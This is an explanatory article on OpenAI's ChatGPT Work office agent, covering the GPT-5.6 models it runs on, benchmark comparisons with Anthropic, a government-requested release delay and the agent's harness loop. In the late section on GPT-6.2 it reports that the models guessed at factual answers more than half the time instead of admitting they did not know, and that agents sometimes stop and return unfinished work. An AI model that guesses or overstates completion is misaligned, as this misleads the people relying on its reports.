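# ChatGPT Work: the agent OpenAI launched in July 2026 to compete with Anthropic

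## What OpenAI launched in July 2026 and why

ChatGPT Work is an AI agent for office work that OpenAI released on 9 July 2026. A user gives it a goal, such as a budget analysis or a campaign brief, and connects it to the apps and files it needs. The agent then works through the steps, for hours if necessary, and produces a document, spreadsheet, slide deck or website. Its closest rival is Claude Cowork, a similar agent that Anthropic launched in January.

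OpenAI changed several other products on the same day, and *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) describes most of these changes. The company opened GPT-5.6, the family of models that ChatGPT Work runs on, to the public in three sizes: Sol, Terra and Luna, from largest to smallest. It merged the separate app for Codex, its coding agent, into a new ChatGPT desktop app for Mac and Windows, and renamed the old desktop app ChatGPT Classic. It also began to shut down Atlas, its web browser.

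Much of the press took its description of the launch from Reuters. Reuters' *OpenAI unveils long-awaited "super app" as rivalry with Anthropic intensifies* called ChatGPT Work a "direct answer" to Claude Cowork, which is Reuters' own phrase and not a quotation from OpenAI. The phrase reached Ukrainian readers on 19 July through Finance.ua's *OpenAI представив нового ШІ-агента для конкуренції з Anthropic*, which credited the Ukrainian agency Ukrinform and linked to the Reuters report.

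### Models, tokens and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. AI companies price usage by the token, and a model that reads a long report and then works on it for an hour uses far more tokens than one that answers a question.

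A chatbot puts such a model into a conversation. The model answers the person's questions, and the person does whatever has to happen next. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. Its model can also write requests for actions, such as opening a file, running a calculation or searching a mailbox. Software around the model carries out each request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. This repeats until the task is complete or the agent needs something from the user.

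The word "agent" is also used more loosely. When OpenAI presented its first browsing agent in January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, defined agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently". The programmer Willison (2025) quoted that definition in *Introducing Operator* and called the term "notoriously vague". The term is vague, since many chatbots can also search the web or run a calculation before they answer. In practice, agents differ from chatbots in degree, by how many steps they take without a person and whether they can change anything outside the conversation.

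A month-end budget review, one of the tasks OpenAI suggested to new users, illustrates the difference. A finance manager has to compare each department's spending with its budget, explain the gaps and report them. With a chatbot, the manager exports the figures from the accounting system, pastes them into the chat and asks where the overspending is. The chatbot replies with a paragraph and perhaps a table. The manager then searches old email to find out why marketing overspent, returns to the chatbot for help with the wording, and builds the slides.

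With an agent, the manager writes one instruction and grants access to the accounts, the mailbox and last month's presentation. The agent finds the planned and actual figures, calculates the differences in a spreadsheet, searches the mail for an invoice or message that explains the marketing gap, and puts the new numbers into last month's slide template. It should stop for approval before sending the slides to anyone.

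The manager also has to check the work differently. In a chat, the manager sees each answer before it goes into the report. If an agent starts from an outdated version of the budget, it will carry the mistake through the spreadsheet, the explanation and the slides, all of which may look finished. OpenAI advised people to begin with a task they know well, which is sensible because they can tell when the result is wrong.

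OpenAI also cited its own finance department, where it said staff had cut month-end close (completing and checking a month's accounts) and forecasting from days to hours. The agent helped them find source data, move it into spreadsheets, reconcile it, make slides and verify the results. OpenAI didn't report an error rate or how many hours staff spent checking, so the example shows the intended use more clearly than the size of the benefit.

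### From a coding tool to an office tool

ChatGPT Work, which is aimed at accountants and sales staff, uses the technology of Codex, a coding agent. A coding agent already has most of what an office agent needs. It can read a folder of files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, and it can keep doing this throughout a long job. Many office tasks can be done the same way. A short program can merge forty spreadsheets or find every row where two ledgers differ, and code can also create slide decks.

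Reuters explained that coding tools are often more capable than standard chatbots but require specialized knowledge. ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork both aim to give non-coders the same abilities without that knowledge. Ty Geri, the product manager for ChatGPT Work, told Reuters that the model's skill at coding could solve problems "across every industry".

By the time of the launch, OpenAI had some evidence of demand from people already using Codex, its tool for programmers, for other work. The company said more than 5 million people were using Codex every week, and more than 1 million were using it for work outside software development. The post does not explain how OpenAI distinguished the two kinds of work, so the second figure is a rough guide.

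The approach used for coding agents only partly transfers to office work, which provides less automatic feedback. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test, but no error appears when a budget report attributes an overspend to the wrong invoice. Although the agent can check its arithmetic by running code, it depends on the documents it has found and the person who reads the report to check which invoice caused the overspend.

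### OpenAI's earlier agents

OpenAI had been working towards such a product for about eighteen months. On 23 January 2025 it released Operator, first to American subscribers of ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan. *Introducing Operator* (2025) describes an agent with its own browser. Its model read screenshots of web pages and responded by clicking, scrolling and typing, so it could use websites without an API. Operator could fill in forms and order groceries, and it handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. OpenAI acknowledged that it had trouble with slideshows and calendars, which office workers would want it to handle early on.

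Deep research followed on 2 February 2025. This agent searched the web for 5 to 30 minutes, could draw on hundreds of sources, and wrote a report with citations. It could also read files the user uploaded. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) warned that the agent sometimes invented facts, could fail to tell authoritative information from rumour, and often did not convey how uncertain a finding was.

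Operator could interact with websites but could not analyse material in depth or write detailed reports. Deep research could do both, but it could not interact with websites or access material behind a login. OpenAI also found that many of the requests users gave Operator were better suited to deep research. It therefore combined the two on 17 July 2025 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*, 2025).

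ChatGPT agent worked on a virtual computer, a simulated machine on OpenAI's servers, with two kinds of browser and a command line for running code. It could produce editable spreadsheets and slides, and OpenAI's examples already included analysing three competitors and making a slide deck. It was more limited than the later ChatGPT Work in several ways. It could read a connected mailbox or calendar, but could change anything there only if the user logged in through the agent's browser. OpenAI conceded that the slides could look "rudimentary". Most paying users got 40 messages a month, which is not many for someone who wants to delegate work every day.

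OpenAI then introduced workspace agents for teams on 22 April 2026. These agents run on Codex in the cloud, so they continue working when their users are offline. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a team describes a workflow it repeats often, builds an agent for it once, and then shares the agent through ChatGPT or Slack. OpenAI's accountants had built one for month-end close that prepared journal entries, reconciled balance sheets and analysed variances in minutes. It also produced working papers with the inputs and control totals that a reviewer needs. ChatGPT Work instead takes a goal from one person, without a team first having to define a workflow and build an agent for it.

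### One app, and the end of Atlas

By this time OpenAI had three separate desktop products: the ChatGPT app, the Codex app and Atlas, a browser launched in October 2025 that could carry out tasks for its user. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI planned to combine them into one "super app". Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, effectively confirmed the plan on X, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to merge Atlas browser, ChatGPT, and Codex*. The merger was meant to reduce fragmentation and speed up development.

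With the July desktop app, OpenAI carried out most of that plan. The app puts Chat, Work and Codex side by side and includes a browser. OpenAI discontinued Atlas as a separate program and moved its agent functions into the new app and a Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) linked the closure to a wider effort at OpenAI to cut side projects and catch up with Anthropic.

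Atlas users had about a month to switch browsers. OpenAI said in a help page, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, that Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. The company told users to save any open pages they wanted to keep, and to export their bookmarks to a file and import them into another browser, because they would not transfer automatically.

### Two companies on the way to the stock market

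The launch came five weeks after Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. OpenAI disclosed its own confidential filing on 8 June, but had not set a date for a listing and said it "may be a while", according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026). At the most recent prices private investors had paid, Anthropic was the more valuable company. It had raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion, compared with $852 billion for OpenAI in March, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026).

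OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for business customers, whom Reuters described as more lucrative than consumers. ChatGPT had made OpenAI well known to consumers, but that does not by itself bring in company contracts. An agent that produces budgets and sales presentations gives employers a clearer reason to pay.

Those employers had begun to worry about cost. An agent uses many more tokens than a chat because it reads files, tries things and rereads its own results. Altman said on launch day that "every enterprise now is thinking about spend", as Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported, and added that Sol needed far fewer tokens for coding work. Reuters described the new agent as a way to use coding tools "without the sticker shock".

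OpenAI officials told Reuters that the new products would be cheaper and more broadly available than those of rivals. Max Weinbach, an analyst at the consulting firm Creative Strategies, gave the claim about price some support. He said that the smallest GPT-5.6 model could complete a task about as well as the largest at one-fifth of the cost. But that compares OpenAI's models with one another, not with Anthropic's. A lower price per token also doesn't necessarily make a job cheaper, because two models can use very different numbers of tokens to finish it.

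On the desktop, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Work to every plan, including the free one, on the first day. On the web and phones, it started with the Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans and promised Plus and Business subscribers access within days. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), free users of ChatGPT Work got only Terra, the middle-sized model, while subscribers to Plus and higher plans could choose among all three models.

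Early testers disagreed on whether the new models beat Anthropic's best. Some testers Axios quoted thought Anthropic's Fable had more raw intelligence but GPT-5.6 was more reliable for regular tasks. The investor Matt Shumer found Fable "quite a bit better" on almost everything he tried. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, recommended GPT-5.6 for everyday tasks and Fable for far more ambitious ones. If Shipper was right, that favoured OpenAI's plan for an office agent, because most office work is routine.

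### The delay at the government's request

OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the request of two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The offices wanted OpenAI to limit access to a small group of approved partners while the administration built a framework for testing new models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to limit a launch.

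Officials were worried about hacking, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help criminals or a foreign intelligence service as much as the people who repair them. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Earlier in June, the Commerce Department had put export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order barred foreigners from using them, and Anthropic took both offline. According to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026), the authorities eased those restrictions only about a week before OpenAI's launch.

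On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would let companies show the government new models up to 30 days before release. The scheme did not yet exist when GPT-5.6 was ready, so OpenAI and the administration improvised. On 24 June, Altman discussed the model with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The same day, he told employees that the company would start with a limited preview, Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati reported in The Information.

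The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was giving access to "a small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. The partners could use the models in Codex or through the API, which lets developers build a model into their own software, but ChatGPT users had to wait. OpenAI complied but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems.

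OpenAI also argued that the danger was limited. In its tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI added that no benchmark could capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for releasing the model in phases.

It is less clear how much power the government had over who got access. OpenAI wrote only that it had told officials about the partners' participation. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that customers needed government clearance, and that in practice OpenAI sent names and officials gave feedback. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told the magazine that the government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime"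 out of older legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, complained that the system was informal and lacked consistent rules. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned that the country would depart from its strategy of favouring innovation "at our peril".

The White House denied that OpenAI had needed permission. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the company a "green light", an official replied that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies" and pointed out that the June order bars mandatory licensing. That is formally correct, and OpenAI also called its cooperation voluntary. A source told Axios that the company had been working with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models. But by the time of the request, OpenAI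 had seen the Commerce Department force its main competitor's best models off the market, which gave it good reason to agree.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested the models during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said afterwards that the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration. Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three models would go on general release on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. It released ChatGPT Work alongside them.

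## The GPT-5.6 models inside the agent, and how they scored

Sol is the flagship of the three GPT-5.6 models that ChatGPT Work ran on at launch. Terra costs half as much per token, and OpenAI said it was competitive with GPT-5.5, the previous generation. Luna is the fastest and cheapest. According to OpenAI, the number in a model's name marks its generation, while Sol, Terra and Luna are lasting classes that the company can update separately.

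### Effort levels

Users can also set an effort level, which controls how much intermediate text GPT-5.6 writes to reason before it answers or acts. More reasoning takes longer and uses more tokens. The API has six levels: none, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. At max, the model has the most time to explore alternatives, run checks and revise its approach. Everyone with GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT Work, including people on the free plan, can turn on max in settings.

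The settings make a large difference to cost. Willison asked all three models for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, at all six levels. Luna's picture cost 0.71 cents at the lowest level, and Sol's cost 48.55 cents at max, about 68 times as much. Sol's tokens cost five times as much as Luna's, so its picture took about 14 times as many tokens.

OpenAI reported that Sol beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, by 13.1 points at its best effort setting and by 11.4 points at medium effort. Raising the effort above medium therefore added only 1.7 points.

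### Ultra and subagents

Ultra is a setting in which several agents, four by default, work on a task in parallel. The main agent divides the task, gives parts of it to subagents (additional model sessions with their own instructions), and combines their results. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI limited ultra to the Pro and Enterprise plans, but Codex users could use it on Plus and higher plans.

The setting suits work that splits into independent parts. For example, four agents can research four competitors at the same time. The setting is less useful for a budget review, because an overspend has to be calculated before an agent can explain it.

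OpenAI compared ultra with a single agent on three tests. With ultra, the score on BrowseComp, in which agents search the web for answers, rose from 90.4% to 92.2%. The score rose from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of demonstrating security flaws in software. The parallel agents finished sooner but used more tokens. The 92.2% that OpenAI's launch post reported for Sol on BrowseComp is the ultra score, and ChatGPT Work subscribers on the Plus plan could not use ultra. None of the three tests involves a spreadsheet or a presentation, so they give little idea of how much ultra would improve one.

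### Programmatic tool calling

An agent normally calls one tool, reads the whole result and then decides on the next call. This is inefficient when the results are long. Suppose a manager wants to know which software suppliers raised their prices during the year, and the answer is in twelve monthly card statements of 2,000 rows each. The agent would have to read all 24,000 rows, most of which have nothing to do with software.

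With programmatic tool calling, the model can write a short program to do the same job:

1. The model writes a program that requests all twelve statements from the accounting tool.
2. The harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools and runs its actions, runs the program. The statements go into the program's memory and the model does not read them.
3. The program picks out the software suppliers, compares their first and last payments, and discards every supplier whose price did not rise.
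4. The program returns the few rows that are left. The model reads these and either answers or writes another program.

The model reads perhaps ten rows instead of 24,000, and it takes one or two turns instead of twelve. OpenAI told developers that the models can "compose and run JavaScript that orchestrates tool calls". Developers no longer have to script each step, because the model writes a program for the task and can change its approach when the results come back. Willison compared the feature to one that Anthropic had added to its web search tool, which uses code to filter results.

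The saving has a drawback, because the data the program discards never reaches the model. If a supplier appears in the statements under its parent company's name, the program may drop it, and the ten remaining rows won't show the mistake. Checking the answer requires looking at the filter as well as the result.

OpenAI announced programmatic tool calling as a feature of its API but did not publish a figure for how much it saves in ChatGPT Work. Lovable, which makes an app-building product, reported that GPT-5.6 needed 35–48% fewer tool calls than the previous model. That reduction reflects every change between the two models, so the part due to programmatic tool calling could be much smaller.

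### The launch scores

OpenAI published dozens of scores on 9 July. The table below covers the tests closest to office work, plus one coding test and one general index. All figures are percentages except GDPval-AA v2, which uses Elo ratings, and the Intelligence Index, which uses its own scale. A dash means OpenAI gave no score at launch.

| Test | Sol | Terra | Luna | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
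|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 52.7 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 62.6 | 50.2 | 45.6 | – | 54.8 |
| BrowseComp | 90.4 | 87.5 | 83.3 | – | 84.3 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,747.8 | 1,593.0 | 1,591.8 | 1,759.6 | 1,600.1 |
| Toolathlon | 58.0 | 53.1 | 53.4 | 61.7 | 59.9 |
| AutomationBench | 18.1 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 17.4 | 15.5 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 64.6 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
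| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1 | 58.9 | 55.0 | 51.2 | 59.9 | 55.7 |

OpenAI gave the most prominence to Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark that a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, built with more than 250 industry experts. The experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks to complete (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Agents' Last Exam*). The benchmark has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, but the team has published only 150 of them so that developers cannot train their models on the rest.

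For each task, the agent receives a description, the input files and a virtual computer with the necessary software. It saves its work in an output folder, and a script compares the work with a reference solution that the agent cannot see. Most tasks have a basic requirement, such as that a file opens without an error. Work that fails this requirement scores zero; otherwise, it scores up to one for quality.

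The researchers publish both the average score and the share of tasks that earned full marks, which differ widely. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, averaged 64.7% on the easiest group of tasks, 36.0% on a group covering all 55 fields and 11.2% on the hardest group. It earned full marks on only 24.0% of tasks overall. OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at 46.9% without naming the measure, but the figure fits the averages much better than the share with full marks. Sol's score of about 53% therefore probably means it earned about half of the available credit and completed well under half of the tasks perfectly.

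Sol's lead over Opus 4.8 on this test was also smaller than the 13.1-point lead over Fable 5 that OpenAI reported in its text. Opus 4.8 scored 45.2% in OpenAI's table, higher than Fable 5, although it was behind Fable 5 on every other test above for which both have scores. Sol led Opus 4.8 by 7.5 points using Sol's score in the table (52.7%), or by 8.4 points using its score in the text (53.6).

Even the order of the two Anthropic models depends on the setup. When Sun and colleagues ran both in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, Fable 5 earned full marks on 22.0% of tasks and Opus 4.8 on 15.8%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* put Fable 5 at 48.7%, up from 40.5%, and did not explain the change. The new score reduces Sol's lead over Fable 5 to 4.9 points. Sol was probably the best of these models on the test in July, but the 13-point gap overstates its lead.

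OSWorld 2.0 tests agents on desktop tasks that require several applications. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for office work, explains that fixed rules check the final files and the state of the computer, and that testers can count either completed tasks or partial credit. Sol scored 62.6% and Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%, and OpenAI added that Sol used 85% fewer output tokens. Sol led Terra by 12 points on this test, compared with about 2 on Agents' Last Exam. People on the free plan, who had only Terra, could expect weaker results when the agent operated desktop software.

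### Where Anthropic led

Fable 5 narrowly beat Sol on GDPval-AA v2. GDPval contains assignments from occupations that contribute heavily to the economy, and *READY or Not* (2026) describes it as comparing a model's finished work with an expert's. The AA version, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. On the standard Elo scale, a model that leads another by d points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons. Fable 5's 11.8-point lead corresponds to winning 51.7% of them, so the two models were practically level. Sol's lead of about 155 points over Terra corresponds to 71%.

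Anthropic's lead was clearer on Toolathlon, in which an agent works with many different software tools. Fable 5 scored 61.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 59.9% and Sol scored 58%. Sol's weakness here is relevant to ChatGPT Work, which relies on connections to other companies' software. Every model scored low on AutomationBench, which OpenAI also listed under tool use. Sol came first with 18.1%, less than a percentage point ahead of Fable 5.

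The largest gap was on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests changes to real software projects. Fable 5 scored 80% and Sol 64.6%. A day before the launch, OpenAI had published an audit estimating that about 30% of the test's tasks were broken. Willison suggested that Sol's result might explain the audit's timing. The broken tasks make the exact scores less reliable, but both models faced them, and they don't by themselves explain a gap of 15 points. On another measure of programming, the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, Sol led Fable 5 by 80 to 77.2.

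The Intelligence Index combines tests of agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. Fable 5 scored 59.9 and Sol 58.9. OpenAI emphasised that Sol completed the tasks in 61% less time and at roughly half the estimated cost, which may matter more to an employer than a one-point difference in score.

### How far the scores apply to office work

OpenAI designed some of the tests itself, including an internal set of management consulting tasks on which Sol scored 43.2% and Fable 5 scored 35.5%. The tasks are close to what ChatGPT Work is for, but outsiders cannot inspect them or repeat the test. Results on public benchmarks are easier to check, and the most independent figures come from groups such as Artificial Analysis that run many companies' models in the same way.

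The cost and speed figures are estimates. OpenAI recorded how its models behave in normal use and then simulated the time and cost of each test. It warned that actual results "may vary substantially". It calculated speed from its fast API service and cost from its regular prices, so a customer would not get the advertised speed at the advertised cost.

Sun and colleagues recorded the totals from actual runs, though with OpenAI's previous model. Across the three groups of tasks, GPT-5.5 in Codex cost $570, while Fable 5 in Claude Code cost $2,402. This supports OpenAI's general claim to be cheaper, but the Codex runs were slower, taking 390 hours in total compared with 213 for Claude Code.

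A model's score also depends on the harness. GPT-5.4 earned full marks on 7.2% of Agents' Last Exam in Codex and on 20.5% in OpenClaw, another agent. GPT-5.5's results varied much less across harnesses, from 19.1% to 24.0%. Overall, Agents' Last Exam found that the choice of model made about three times as much difference as the choice among well-built harnesses.

GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, is a more extreme case. The ARC-AGI-3 test requires an agent to explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its own goals, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that the model scored 62.7% on this test in the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter for OpenAI's own system. OpenAI put the higher figure in its announcement.

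ChatGPT Work has its own harness, instructions, tools and approval checks. OpenAI confirmed in September that ChatGPT Work uses the same version of Sol as the API, while ordinary ChatGPT conversations use a slightly different one. It also cautioned that its test results may differ from results in ChatGPT, because the instructions and available tools are different. The July scores therefore apply to the model in ChatGPT Work, but they do not measure how well the whole product works.

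The tests also leave out the work of finding the right files. In Agents' Last Exam, the input files are already in a folder when the agent starts, while in an office someone first has to find last month's budget among several versions. Even with the right files, understanding the task can be the main difficulty. Sun and colleagues traced about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to a misunderstanding of the task or a poor choice of approach. The agents often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote improvised scripts where a professional would have used the proper software.

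Results also varied widely by field, so an overall score is a poor guide to how a model will do in any one department. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged about 50–55% on business and legal tasks but less than 25% on education tasks.

Most of these scores also reveal little about consistency, which matters for work that recurs every month. One exception is a measure in the agent test τ-bench, cited in *READY or Not*, that counts a success only if the agent completes the same task in each of several attempts. Even a high success rate falls quickly under this rule. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting a monthly report right, and each month is independent, its chance of a year without an error is 0.9^12, or about 28%.

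### GPT-6 and later models

OpenAI has since added several newer models to the agent. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, from a new class above Sol, began to roll out on 3 September. GPT-6.1 Sol followed a few weeks later at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled it after the model failed to meet the company's safety and alignment standards in internal tests. On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

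In September, OpenAI published new scores on five of the tests in the July table. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores differ from July's on OSWorld 2.0 and the Intelligence Index. On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI switched to tasks that need no internet access and gave partial credit, while the Intelligence Index had a new version.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
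| Agents' Last Exam | 53.6 | 59.3 | 55.5 | – |
| OSWorld 2.0 (offline, partial credit) | 65.7 | 72.6 | 70.2 | – |
| AutomationBench | 18.1 | 41.4 | 26.9 | 31.4 |
| BrowseComp | 90.4 | 91.5 | 90.8 | – |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 60.9 | 61.2 | 63.1 | 65.7 |

Astra improved on Sol most on AutomationBench, where it more than doubled Sol's score within two months. Astra was also faster at using a computer. OpenAI estimated that it took about 40 minutes per OSWorld task, compared with 75 for Sol. On the Intelligence Index, Astra gained only 0.3 points and remained behind both Anthropic models.

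OpenAI's September tables did not include Toolathlon or SWE-Bench Pro, and EconoTimes noted the lack of a GDPval result. These are three of the four July tests on which Anthropic had led. Anthropic still led on the fourth, the Intelligence Index.

OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra gained a further 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, which would bring the score to 64.5% if the baseline was the same as in September. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that OpenAI also claimed Astra was 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, although Fable's result excluded nine tasks on which a substitute model had replaced it. OpenAI also said that Astra passed more than twice as many tasks as Fable 5.2 on a test of legal assignments from Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers.

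Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 eight days earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) promoted Fable 5.2's abilities in coding, reasoning and vision. Fable 5.2 kept first place on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came second, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, the same as GPT-6 Astra, at about 15% of the cost per task. The index had moved to version 5 by then, so these scores are not comparable with those from July or September.

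The models showed some weaknesses in the same tests. GPT-6.2 Astra did no better than its predecessor on the Coding Agent Index, and GPT-6.2 Sol lost 3 points, mainly because it more often left key facts out of its answers to questions about code. Artificial Analysis also found that when the models could not answer a factual question correctly, Astra guessed 59% of the time and Sol 55%, instead of saying they did not know. An office worker would usually prefer the agent to admit that it could not find a figure.

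Plus and Pro subscribers can choose either GPT-6.2 model in ChatGPT Work. Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) explains that Business users may have access, depending on their seat and permissions, while Enterprise and Edu customers need an administrator to turn the models on. OpenAI did not mention the Free and Go plans, and it describes the models as a preview in the desktop app. However, new Work chats that use Astra or Sol by default switch to the new version automatically. A company that has tested the agent on its own reports may therefore need to test it again, even if nobody has changed a setting.

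Early reactions were less favourable than the scores. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported that some testers said GPT-6.2 got stuck in unproductive loops, stopped before finishing a task or gave confusing answers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that neither model met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its employees when tested on real tasks from the group. OpenAI said that some early reviewers had missed last-minute improvements to the models, but acknowledged that the experience of using them could still be better.

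## How the agent carries out a task

ChatGPT Work runs on the same harness as Codex. The harness assembles everything the model reads, carries out the actions the model requests, and records the results. Bolin, an engineer at OpenAI, described this process in January in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026). The article covers the version of Codex that programmers run on their own computers, so some details may differ in ChatGPT Work.

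Much of what outsiders know about ChatGPT Work comes from *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026). Shlok, who writes about the memory systems of AI products, spent several days examining the agent about three weeks after its launch. He used Codex to help explore it and linked to the conversations behind his claims.

### From a request to a slide deck

OpenAI recommends ChatGPT Work over an ordinary chat when a task takes several steps or needs information from several apps. *Getting started with ChatGPT Work* gives the example of a team dinner. The restaurant's email is in Gmail, the headcount and dietary restrictions are in Slack, and the agent uses both to draft a reply.

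Making a slide deck is a larger job of the same sort. Suppose an account manager needs ten slides for Thursday's meeting with a client called Acme. OpenAI advises users to describe the result they want and add any files, constraints and review criteria. The manager attaches last quarter's deck and a sales spreadsheet, and asks for the same layout as last time and for every total to match the spreadsheet.

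The harness adds instructions and context to this request before the model reads it. In Codex, the prompt starts with general instructions and a list of the tools the model can use, followed by the rules on file and network access, any standing instructions from the user, and the name of the folder the agent is working in. The manager's request comes last. Each item has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it, so OpenAI's instructions rank above the user's. Shlok found that ChatGPT Work also supplies a summary of recent tasks and a profile of the user.

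Codex has a tool that lets the model write a plan and update it as it works. For the Acme deck, the plan might be to read the old slides, calculate the quarter's sales, search Slack for complaints from the client, draw the charts and build the new slides. If the Slack search turns up a late delivery that deserves its own slide, the model can add that slide to the plan.

The model then requests its first action, perhaps a command that lists the attached files. The harness runs the command, adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt, and sends the whole prompt back to the model, which requests the next action. According to Shlok, the agent can make a folder for Acme, copy the source material into it, analyse the figures with code, and save the charts and slides there. It can also give part of the job, such as research on Acme's competitors, to a subagent.

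This cycle ends when the model writes a message to the manager instead of requesting another action. The message may be a notice that the deck is ready or a question, such as which of two sales figures is correct. When the manager answers, the harness adds the reply to the record and the cycle starts again. The manager can also follow the agent's progress and change its direction while it works. Some important actions need the manager's approval.

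In Bolin's account, the cycle has no separate stage for checking the work. To check that the totals match the spreadsheet, the model has to request that check like any other action. It can also write its closing message too early, in which case the harness returns an unfinished deck. Some testers complained that GPT-6.2 stopped before finishing tasks, which this design allows. It helps to include the checks in the original request, as the manager did with the totals.

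ChatGPT Work shows the finished slides in a viewer inside the app. Since October, subscribers with access to the newer ChatGPT Slides have been able to edit the text and charts directly, ask for further changes, and work on the same deck with colleagues. They can export it to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides, according to OpenAI's Chinese-language release notes, *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (2026). If the manager asks for an extra slide in the same conversation, the agent continues working in the folder it made for the task.

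### Keeping a long task going

According to Shlok, ChatGPT Work inherited from Codex the ability to work on a task for hours. By contrast, Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) reported that tasks in the Agent Mode of OpenAI's Atlas browser tended to stop after a few minutes.

A long task is difficult partly because the prompt keeps growing. At every step, the harness sends the model the full record, including all earlier requests and results. If the first prompt has p tokens and each step adds k more, the harness sends a total of Np + kN(N − 1)/2 tokens over N steps. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens and 200 steps that add 1,000 tokens each, the last prompt is 209,000 tokens long and the harness sends about 21.9 million tokens in total.

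OpenAI avoids most of this repeated work through prompt caching, which stores and reuses the model's computation on the part of a prompt it has already processed. In the example, the model would process only about 209,000 tokens of new input instead of 21.9 million. Caching works only if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the old one, so Codex adds new messages at the end and avoids editing earlier ones, even when the user changes the agent's permissions halfway through. Bolin wrote that an early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, so the text no longer matched and the model had to process the prompts again.

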